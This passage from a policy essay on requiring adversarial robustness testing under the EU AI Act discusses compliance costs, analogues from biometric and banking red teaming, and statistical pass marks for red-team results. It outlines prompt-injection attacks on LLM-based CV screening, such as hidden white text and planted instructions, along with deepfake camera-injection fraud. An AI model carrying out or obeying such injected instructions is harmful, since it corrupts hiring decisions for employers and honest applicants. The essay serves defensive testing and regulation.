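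Another objection is that compliance work takes staff away from defending against more likely attacks. A security team that spends its year on gradient attacks has less time for the simple tricks that Apruzzese and colleagues found on phishing pages. A rule that only requires testing and reporting would divert much less effort than one that requires a passing score. Running a free toolkit on an ordinary image classifier may take a few days, but retraining the model until it reaches a required score could take months and may have to be repeated for every new version.

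### What would it cost?

Critics of the Act talk mostly about its cost, especially for small companies. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment mainly bought time. The German AI association KIBV (2026) quotes a mid-sized company that spent "enormous resources" on compliance without adding any real value to its product. That is one company's account, chosen by an association that lobbies for lighter rules, though KIBV calls it representative.

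Most of the large cost figures in this debate come from one study, which the Commission ordered before it proposed the Act. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) gives a cost of up to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees and no quality management system, and up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), an industry association, uses the €319,000 as the upper limit for initial costs and gives up to €150,000 a year afterwards. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* (Mueller) gives a cost of up to €400,000 for a small or mid-sized company.

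The think tank CEPS (2021), which led the study, replied to Mueller that only companies without an existing quality management system pay these sums in full. A 50-person company that already had one would pay between €159,000 and €202,000 in the first year.

These figures provide very little information about attack testing. They cover setting up and running a quality management system, securing the company's information, writing documents and paying for audits. None of the items is an attack on the model, so dropping a toolkit requirement would hardly change the total. Of the €216,000 to €319,000 for the 50-person company, about €60,000 to €88,000 would go to outside auditors and reviewers. A provider of recruitment or credit-scoring software could avoid most of that expense because it can assess its own system.

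Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of testing separately. For an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, they put the annual cost of meeting all the requirements at €29,277. Robustness and accuracy account for €10,733, or 37%. This covers work on accuracy as well as tests against adversarial examples, and it breaks down as follows:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 79 hours of staff time at €32 an hour | €2,533 |
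| 5% of a data scientist's working year | €3,200 |
| Outside security testing | €5,000 |

The last figure looks too low. The study lists a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into the system, at €5,000 to €10,000. It also lists 30 hours of red teaming at €200 an hour, which should come to €6,000 but appears as €5,000. The total is only large enough to include one of the two. A provider that bought both would pay €16,733 to €21,733 for robustness and accuracy, about half of a new total of €35,000 to €40,000. Experts who reviewed the study's estimates also thought that €32 an hour was too little for AI specialists, and that testing might cost more than assumed because no common procedures existed. A third to a half of the compliance cost per system, excluding quality management, is therefore a reasonable estimate for this work. The estimate dates from 2021, and AI agents that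 can now design attacks for a few dollars may have made some of the work cheaper.

The European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives a much lower headline figure of €6,000 to €7,000 per application, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Commission left out the €10,733 because it expected this to be a new cost only for companies that didn't already follow good practice. If that is right, a testing mandate would cost little but also change little, because most providers already test. If many providers don't test, the mandate would cost more but could also achieve more.

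*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a newer Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. This figure doesn't match the estimates in the 2021 study or the impact assessment, and its origin is unclear, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed.

Uncertainty about the rules raises compliance costs. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that compliance and verification would cost 34% more without harmonised standards, or €68 million to €204 million a year across the EU. The 34% comes from a survey of companies that had signed up to a voluntary AI pledge. It seems to count the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase; without them, the average would be about 57%. Either figure is a point in favour of naming a toolkit in a standard, because a small company could then run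 the listed attacks without paying a consultant to work out which ones a regulator might expect.

### Looking for evidence

The closest example of an AI testing mandate whose effects have been studied concerns discrimination, not attacks. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 paper called *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18. The law leaves employers a lot of room to decide whether their software is covered, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking it. They also didn't measure whether hiring became fairer. A robustness testing mandate may likewise produce few public tests if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

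Biometric systems, such as face and fingerprint recognition, are the closest comparison for evidence about attackers. They are also machine-learning systems that people deliberately try to fool, and their developers have had a common testing standard since 2017.

### Fake faces and fingerprints

A presentation attack shows a biometric sensor something fake, such as a printed photograph, a silicone mask or a fingerprint cast in gelatine. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3, revised in 2023, describes how to test whether a system notices. The laboratory makes repeated attempts with each kind of fake, has real users try the system as well, and reports several error rates:

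- The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that the detector accepts as real.
- The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of real users that the detector rejects as fake.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate is the share of fakes that get through the whole system, which must both accept the fake as real and match it to the victim.

Suppose a laboratory tests a detector with 100 photographs, 100 replayed videos and 100 masks, and it accepts 0, 2 and 30 of them. The average error rate is 10.7%, but the standard requires a separate rate for each kind of fake, which shows that masks work 30% of the time. The rate for real users matters because a detector could stop every attack by rejecting everybody. The last rate covers more than a normal ART test because it measures the whole system, not just one model inside it.

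ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets no pass mark, and organisations that use the standard add their own. NIST's 2017 digital identity guidelines recommended that systems tested according to the standard resist at least 90% of attempts with each relevant kind of fake. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric components using tests based on the standard. Google's rules for Android phones use a similar measure and count a face or fingerprint lock as "strong" only if fakes get through no more than 7% of the time. France has certified remote identity-checking services since 2021, through a process that includes attacks on the biometric check.

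Tests like these separate good products from bad ones. In 2023, NIST published test results for 82 face-recognition programs from 45 developers, all designed to spot fakes. Buyers could not have learned from the developers' advertising that some programs caught two or three of the nine kinds of attack well, but none caught all nine.

Certification tests also miss flaws. In February 2019, Samsung's Galaxy S10 became the first phone with a FIDO-certified fingerprint sensor. That October, a British user found that anyone's finger could unlock her phone after she had fitted a cheap gel screen protector. The sensor had read the protector's pattern as part of her fingerprint. The tests had covered fake fingers, but nobody had thought to include a real finger used with a screen protector. Samsung fixed the fault with an update.

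### When attackers skip the camera

ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers attacks at the sensor. An injection attack bypasses the sensor by sending a video directly to the software, for example through a program that mimics a webcam. The video might be a deepfake of the victim, with no mask edge or screen glare for the detector to find. The fraudsters in the Chinese tax case used this method to bypass a phone's camera.

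Injection attacks became more common as more companies checked identities online. The research firm Gartner wrote in February 2024 that they had risen by 200% in 2023, although presentation attacks were still more common. Gartner did not give the number of attacks, and most of the other figures come from firms that sell detection software. Attackers do use the untested route, and testing at the camera may be part of the reason, but the evidence does not establish that. Deepfake software also became cheaper and better in the same years, and the Chinese fraud had begun in 2018, when few systems had been through the new tests.

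Standards were slow to address injection attacks. CEN, one of the two bodies drafting the AI Act's standards, published CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification for detecting them, in November 2024, seven years after the first edition of ISO/IEC 30107-3. The CEN specification separates the method of injection, such as a fake webcam, from the injected material, such as a deepfake, so that laboratories can test combinations of the two. A project for an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, followed. NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines added controls against injection attacks, and ETSI's 2025 standard for remote identity checks also covers them.

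Biometric testing is in some ways easier than testing under a toolkit mandate would be. The detector only has to distinguish real from fake, and an attack has an obvious goal. Independent laboratories do much of the testing with physical fakes and finished devices. The AI Act, by contrast, covers systems as different as X-ray readers and CV screeners, and providers may assess most of them themselves. If attackers could stay ahead of the biometric standard for seven years, a fixed list of attacks for all high-risk AI would probably become outdated at least as quickly.

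### A basic checklist

Britain's Cyber Essentials is further from AI but has better data. It covers five basic technical controls. An organisation can fill in a questionnaire that a certifier checks, or pay for the "Plus" version, which adds independent testing. Either certificate lasts a year.

In a 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark said that certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to make an insurance claim. She presented this as proof that the scheme works.

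The comparison doesn't prove that, because organisations choose whether to get certified, and those that do may already have been more careful. The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 current and former users, who thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators note that these organisations may be more security-minded than most, and may also be overconfident.

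Carefulness alone probably doesn't explain the whole 92% difference in claims. Even if all certified organisations were careful and all others were careless, a certificate that did nothing would produce that difference only if careful organisations claimed less than a twelfth as often as careless ones. If the groups were mixed at all, the gap would have to be even wider. But the groups may differ in other ways too. Some certified organisations get cyber insurance as part of the package, and a company that received a policy as an extra may be less likely to use it than one that went looking for cover. The scheme probably reduces claims, but by less than 92%.

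Pye Tait Consulting also cite a 2015 study by Jose Such and colleagues in which the controls dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined. This is good evidence that the controls work when an organisation applies them, but weaker evidence about whether a certificate gets organisations to apply them or what attackers do next. In the survey, 85% of users said the scheme had improved their understanding of the risks, which supports the argument that a requirement makes people look at them. Users also rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never been certified. These ratings show no sign of false assurance from the certificate, though the more worried organisations may have been the ones that applied.

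The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* contrasted the minister's claim with record levels of cyberattacks in Britain. Those attacks are weak evidence against Cyber Essentials, because only about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, or roughly 0.6%, held a certificate. The scheme is mostly voluntary, although some customers and government contracts require it. A true mandate would also reach careless organisations, which have the most to gain but are also the most likely to fill in the form without changing anything.

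The comparison with AI is weakest on the technical side. Installing updates and changing default passwords reliably closes known holes with little effort. No setting does the same for adversarial examples. A provider could use an AI checklist to find where its model is weak, but in many cases the checklist couldn't include a dependable fix.

### Attack exercises for banks

Financial regulators use a more demanding method. In 2018, the European Central Bank introduced TIBER-EU, a common framework for testing banks and other financial institutions with simulated attacks. Specialists first study which criminals or governments are likely to target the institution and how they work. A red team then uses those methods against the institution's live systems, and the staff who defend them aren't told about the test. Afterwards, both sides review what happened. The institution doesn't pass or fail,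 but it must write a plan to fix the problems.

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by their supervisors to go through such an exercise at least every three years. The red team's active phase lasts at least 12 weeks. The largest banks must hire outside testers, and firms that use their own staff must bring in outsiders for every third test. At the end, the supervisor confirms that the firm carried out the test as the rules require, but this does not confirm that the firm is secure.

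Red-team testing avoids several faults of a toolkit mandate. The team can attack more than the model, for example by guessing a password, tricking an employee or exploiting a supplier. It bases its attacks on what real attackers do, and the firm can't train for a known list of attacks. The team could also attack a bank's credit-scoring model if it were part of a critical service, but the testers might not know how.

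It is hard to say whether banks suffer fewer successful attacks as a result. The findings are confidential, and there seems to be no public comparison of tested and untested institutions. Such a comparison would be difficult to interpret anyway, because supervisors choose the most important firms, which also attract the most attackers. Tested banks could therefore have more incidents than smaller, untested ones even if the exercises worked well. This bias would make testing look less effective than it is, the opposite of the bias in the Cyber Essentials figures.

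Regulators do publish a summary of common weaknesses. Britain has run a similar programme, CBEST, since 2014, and the Bank of England and its fellow regulators have reported problems such as weak access controls and software missing the latest security updates. These are ordinary faults in well-funded institutions that knew a regulator was watching, and ART would not have found any of them.

The method doesn't scale easily to all high-risk AI. A 12-week exercise makes sense for a large bank but could cost a small recruitment company more than the product earns, and experienced red teams are scarce. The interval between compulsory exercises is also long for machine learning, since a model that a bank retrains every quarter would go through about a dozen versions in that time.

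## How could a requirement test more than a toolkit does?

A requirement could make providers choose attacks that suit the product, test the whole system and give skilled people time to look for new ways to attack it. Researchers and officials have proposed several versions. Most would keep a toolkit run as one piece of evidence, and all would cost more, mainly because they need more expert time. No published results seem to show that any of them makes AI systems more secure, so the case for each rests on argument and on experience in other fields.

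### Different tests for different uses

Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost in Vagueness* that a provider can't test robustness until it has decided which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against which changes. A filter that picks videos for children should almost never let a harmful one through, even if it blocks many good ones. A shop may accept false alarms from a system that spots shoplifters. Robust accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, so it could hide a high rate of the kind that matters.

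They compare two studies of medical image classifiers. In one, researchers tested a classifier that detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, using six attacks, including PGD and AutoAttack, at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a classifier to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital, then tested it on American ones. This comparison supports the argument less than it seems to, because the tuberculosis test concerns accidental change (Article 15, paragraph 4), the kidney test concerns attacks (paragraph 5), and a high-risk product would have to meet both paragraphs. The fact that the researchers asked different questions doesn't show that nobody would attack a tuberculosis classifier.

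The trouble with ε on loan applications shows that the general point still holds. Tamponi and colleagues want a general standard with more detailed ones beneath it, each listing the changes that matter in one field and ways to test for them. They also propose a repository of methods that the standards bodies maintain and providers can contribute to, because standards go out of date. The plan would require a lot of drafting by committees that are already late. Providers' contributions would be for information only, so using one wouldn't create a presumption of conformity, and a provider has a reason to propose a method that its own product passes.

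*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a general standard that defines the families of tests and the records to keep, with a "profile" for each sector that sets the thresholds. The same laboratory could then use the same software on a medical product and a railway product, with different pass marks. Where nobody knows the right threshold, the paper suggests releasing the product in stages and monitoring it for problems. This is probably the easier scheme to put into practice, but a profile would often have to specify more than thresholds, because an X-ray reader and a CV screener face very different attacks.

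### Securing the system around the model

*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the Act as first proposed, interprets the cybersecurity requirement as applying to the whole AI system and not directly to its components. On this reading, the provider assesses the risks to the system and may compensate for a weak model with safeguards elsewhere. For example, a hospital could accept only images that come straight from its own scanners, which would give outsiders far fewer chances to add noise.

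The Joint Research Centre also accepts that safeguards outside the model won't always be enough, and that some high-risk systems built on emerging technology may be unable to comply. A regulator who took this seriously would sometimes keep a product off the market, which a duty to run a toolkit and report the score would never do.

This approach is weak because a provider can name an outside safeguard for almost any fault in its model. Somebody has to test the safeguard too. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques* describes one way to connect model tests to rules for the system. Advai attacks a model to find the conditions in which it starts to fail, then sets limits on the model's use. This makes sense for fog or a tilted camera, but an attacker can look for an input within the limits that still makes the model fail. Advai acknowledges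 that its testing isn't exhaustive and that experts need to keep re-evaluating the system.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that connects a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers have long used them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to language models under the AI Act.

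Their cases start with a broad claim, such as that a system resists attack in a particular use, and divide it into narrower claims that tests can support. They also include "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim despite the evidence. A recruitment company might claim that hidden text doesn't change an applicant's score, and offer 300 failed attacks as evidence. One defeater would be that all 300 attacks used PDF files, but the web form also accepts Word files. The company would then have to test Word files, stop accepting them or withdraw the claim. A toolkit report has no obvious place for this kind of doubt.

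Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues arrange the safeguards in five layers: the user interface, checks on the input, the model, checks on the output, and whatever people or programs do with that output. A sixth layer manages the others as new attacks appear. They expect some attacks to succeed, so an assurance case must also explain how the system copes when they do. They illustrate the method with two examples, one on computer code and one on ordinary language, but do not test whether it makes a product safer.

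An assurance case can also be persuasive and wrong. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire in flight and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people responsible for it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. A provider that assesses its own product could easily make the same kind of assumption. The method therefore needs a critical reader from outside the provider, and paying for that reader's time is probably the main cost.

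### Independent red teams and tests in the field

Bisconti and Galisai would require attack testing by people who are organisationally independent of the developers. These testers could come from another department, which would cost less than hiring an outside firm, but they would answer to the same employer as the developers. The exercises that DORA requires of banks are an example of a stricter version.

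Public exercises can bring in many more people. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) covers three large ones, including a 2024 event in which members of the public tried to get three language models to break their rules, and a Singaporean challenge on bias across nine countries and languages. These crowds are good at finding unexpected outputs, but they are less suited to attacking a company's recruitment system, because the company would first have to give them access.

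The most ambitious attempt to test AI in working conditions is a military programme, DARPA's *SABER*. According to its page, researchers have usually tested attacks in simulations or under close control, so the risks to AI on a battlefield remain "largely unknown". SABER is meant to build a red team that attacks self-driving ground vehicles and aircraft. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing has been "overly focused on the model", when an enemy could also interfere with sensors, data links or the surroundings. He also told DARPA that nobody had fully explored how an enemy might combine these methods. The plan was to spend four months preparing and nine on exercises with ground vehicles, then repeat the exercises with drones.

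DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. Kitware (2026), one of the contractors, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May 2026 that includes field tests, so the work is continuing. No recruitment company could pay for testing on that scale, though much of the money pays for developing methods and software that later testers might reuse.

### Where to put the pass mark

Each of these approaches still needs a rule for deciding whether a result is good enough. Suppose an attack fails in every one of n attempts. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of that clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

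p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failed attempts, the bound is about 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the minimum as 299.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can make 200 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If 3,000 test attempts produce no successes, the upper bound on the success rate falls to 0.1% and the attacker's chance to at most 18%. Limiting that chance to 5% would take about 11,700 test attempts without a success, or 58 for every attempt the attacker can make.

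The 200 attempts don't have to come from one person. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found hidden instructions or similar text in about 1% of real CVs. At that rate, an employer with 20,000 applications would receive about 200 doctored ones, and if 1% of those succeeded, two would work on average. The employer could probably tolerate two undeserved interviews. But if each success made the software send other applicants' records to a stranger, even one would be too many. The pass mark has to depend on the harm, so one product may need several pass marks.

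The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but test prompts often aren't. Suppose a tester writes 12 templates and makes 25 variations of each. If results within a template have a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 prompts are equivalent to about 88 independent ones under a standard correction that Kaur uses. The upper bound then rises from 1% to a little over 3%.

Adaptive attacks are even harder to count. If a red teamer sends a hundred messages and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts that as one trial. If ten separate campaigns all failed, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26% per campaign. Few companies could afford 300 campaigns.

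Kaur proposes measuring how well the red team can tell weak systems from strong ones. If the team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, a failed campaign is nine times as likely against a strong system as against a weak one. By Kaur's calculation, this is as informative as about 4,400 prompts without a failure, in a test where a weak system fails once in 1,000 prompts and a strong one half as often. But if the team breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely against a strong system. These percentages are invented for illustration. A tester could estimate the rate for weak systems by attacking a version of the product with its defences switched off. The rate for strong systems is harder to measure because nobody can be sure which systems are strong.

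Providers could also keep testing until they pass. If attacks on a system succeed 1% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 300 attempts will all fail. A provider that ran this test 20 times would have a 63% chance of getting at least one clean result to show the regulator. Kaur recommends registering the test plan and decision criteria in advance, and a requirement should also make providers report every run.

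Even a perfect score applies only to the kind of attack in the test. If white text in a PDF fails 300 times, that doesn't show how often an instruction on the applicant's website would work. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found little resemblance, but those queries came from ordinary use, and there was no large public collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with. Recruitment is better placed than most fields because researchers have collected some of the tricks that applicants use.

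### A test plan for CV screening

A product might accept CVs as PDF or Word files, extract the text and have a rented language model score each applicant from 1 to 10. The recruiter would see only applicants who score 7 or more.

On its own, a toolkit run would send a fixed list of known attacks to the model. A tester using garak would have to add a check on the score. The run would show whether tricks that are already public work on the model, and it is cheap enough to repeat often. It would not test the web form, the text extraction, the staff accounts or the recruiter.

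*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) sorts the checks a provider could make into tests and "controls", such as procedures and records. For resistance to attack, it lists only red teaming, applied to the provider's processes and the finished product rather than to the model. A fuller plan for the CV screener would include both tests and controls.

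The requirement would start with a threat model. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025) tests four kinds of attack on CV screening: instructions to the model, invisible keywords, invented experience, and text that misstates what the job requires. Each can go in four places in a CV, making 16 combinations. The provider would add other attackers, such as someone who sells ready-made hidden text or an employee who can change the cut-off, and estimate how many attempts each could make.

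The provider also has to define a successful attack. A CV that usually gets a 6 will sometimes get a 7 without any attack. Starting with CVs that reliably score 3 or less would avoid counting such changes as successes, but it would miss smaller effects. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites an experiment in which hidden self-promotion reliably improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them cheated. The plan should therefore also measure how often hidden text reverses the order of two similar candidates, compared with how often the order changes by chance.

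Testers would next submit complete files through the real web form and compare the text the model receives with the page a recruiter sees. The comparison can expose white text, whatever its wording. They would also include CVs from honest applicants, because scanned documents often have an invisible layer of machine-read text, and a filter that rejected all hidden text would reject those applicants too. *ResumeShield* treats every hiding method as a way to get an applicant's text to the place where the model takes its instructions, so testers should also try visible instructions. An ordinary penetration test would cover the staff accounts.

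Adaptive red teaming would follow, with perhaps five campaigns by people who don't share their results until the end. Each campaign would have a fixed limit, such as the 800 queries per scenario that Nasr and colleagues allowed their automated search. The testers would first show they can beat the product without its defences. They could also practise on the rented model in private, as an applicant could. Any attack that worked would join the fixed list for future runs.

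Bisconti and Galisai want providers to decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. For this product, a rewritten prompt or a model update could trigger the fixed run and the whole-system tests. A new source of text, such as applicants' websites, would also require new red teaming. Since the supplier might update the model without notice, the provider could repeat the fixed run weekly.

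To monitor the product in use, the provider would log each CV's extracted text, its score and the version of the model. Staff would read a random sample of CVs from both sides of the cut-off. The original files matter too, because nobody can investigate hidden text after the company deletes the file that contained it. But CVs are personal data, so the provider would need a good reason to keep them and a date for deleting them.

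The last step is reporting incidents. Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report serious incidents. According to Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues, these include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. One applicant cheating their way to an interview probably doesn't count as a serious incident. A better requirement would make employers report smaller incidents to the provider and make the provider warn its other customers.

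| Step | Harm it would catch | Harm that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed toolkit run | Known instructions that raise a score, including old ones that work again after an update | New wording, and attacks on anything outside the model |
| Threat model | Attacks that the provider would otherwise have forgotten to test | Attacks by people the provider didn't think of |
| Whole-system tests | Text that only the model sees, weak passwords, honest CVs that a filter rejects | Wording that someone has designed to beat the defences |
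| Adaptive red teaming | New wording that works on this particular product | Attacks that take more skill or time than the testers had |
| Retesting | Openings that an update or a new source of text creates | Changes by suppliers between tests |
| Monitoring | Attacks in use that no tester tried | Doctored CVs that look ordinary, and any harm done before somebody notices |
| Incident reports | The same trick used on other employers | Attacks that nobody detects |

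None of these steps would reliably catch an applicant who invents five years of experience in visible text. The model would read the CV correctly, and the employer would have to check references to discover the lie.

### Could regulators make this work?

Skilled testers are scarce. *AI Integrity* (2026), which recommends government-led red teams for frontier AI companies, notes that conventional security teams typically lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, while machine-learning specialists may not know how state-backed intruders operate. The EU's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) promises more capacity for evaluation but focuses on frontier models before release. Running a fixed toolkit first would help because providers could fix known faults before the experts arrive, and AI agents can already design some attacks cheaply. Regulators could also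 ease the shortage by reserving outside red teaming for new products, major changes and spot checks, but many small providers would probably still wait a long time for a good team.

Another objection is that regulators can't compare the results. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses worked, while the second had only one response. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The program that judges the responses can also distort a comparison. In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different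 mix of mistakes on each system.

Scores from a fixed run are largely comparable if the standard specifies the attacks, the number of tries and the judge, and if testers check the judge separately on each product. Open-ended testing doesn't need to produce a comparable score. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an "existence proof", which shows that a fault exists without measuring how common it is. A regulator could ask for a list of the faults and the effort it took to find them, without ranking products by the number of faults.

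Providers will also object that outsiders could learn their trade secrets. A red team can do a lot through the same web form that applicants use, although it would miss faults that are easier to find with access to the prompts and filters. The Act already requires authorities to protect confidential information, including source code, and a contract can bind private testers to do the same. Keeping the test set secret also helps, because developers can't tune a product to attacks they haven't seen. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold these sets and control access. But fewer outsiders could then check whether the attacks were any good.

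Regulators understandably prefer tests that another laboratory can repeat, but a language model's results vary even when the test is run the same way each time. Bisconti and Galisai would instead require the result to stay within a stated range when testers vary the conditions. They would also have providers supply an environment where others can rerun the test.

A red team's search can't be repeated in this way, but any laboratory can retest an attack the team finds. If hidden text raises a CV's score from 3 to 9, for example, the laboratory can submit the same file 100 times and report how often it works. An unsuccessful search leaves no attack to retest. A regulator could therefore reject a product because of an attack that a red team found, but shouldn't approve one just because the team found nothing. The regulator would also need to know how long the team searched, what access it had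 and whether it could break a version without defences.
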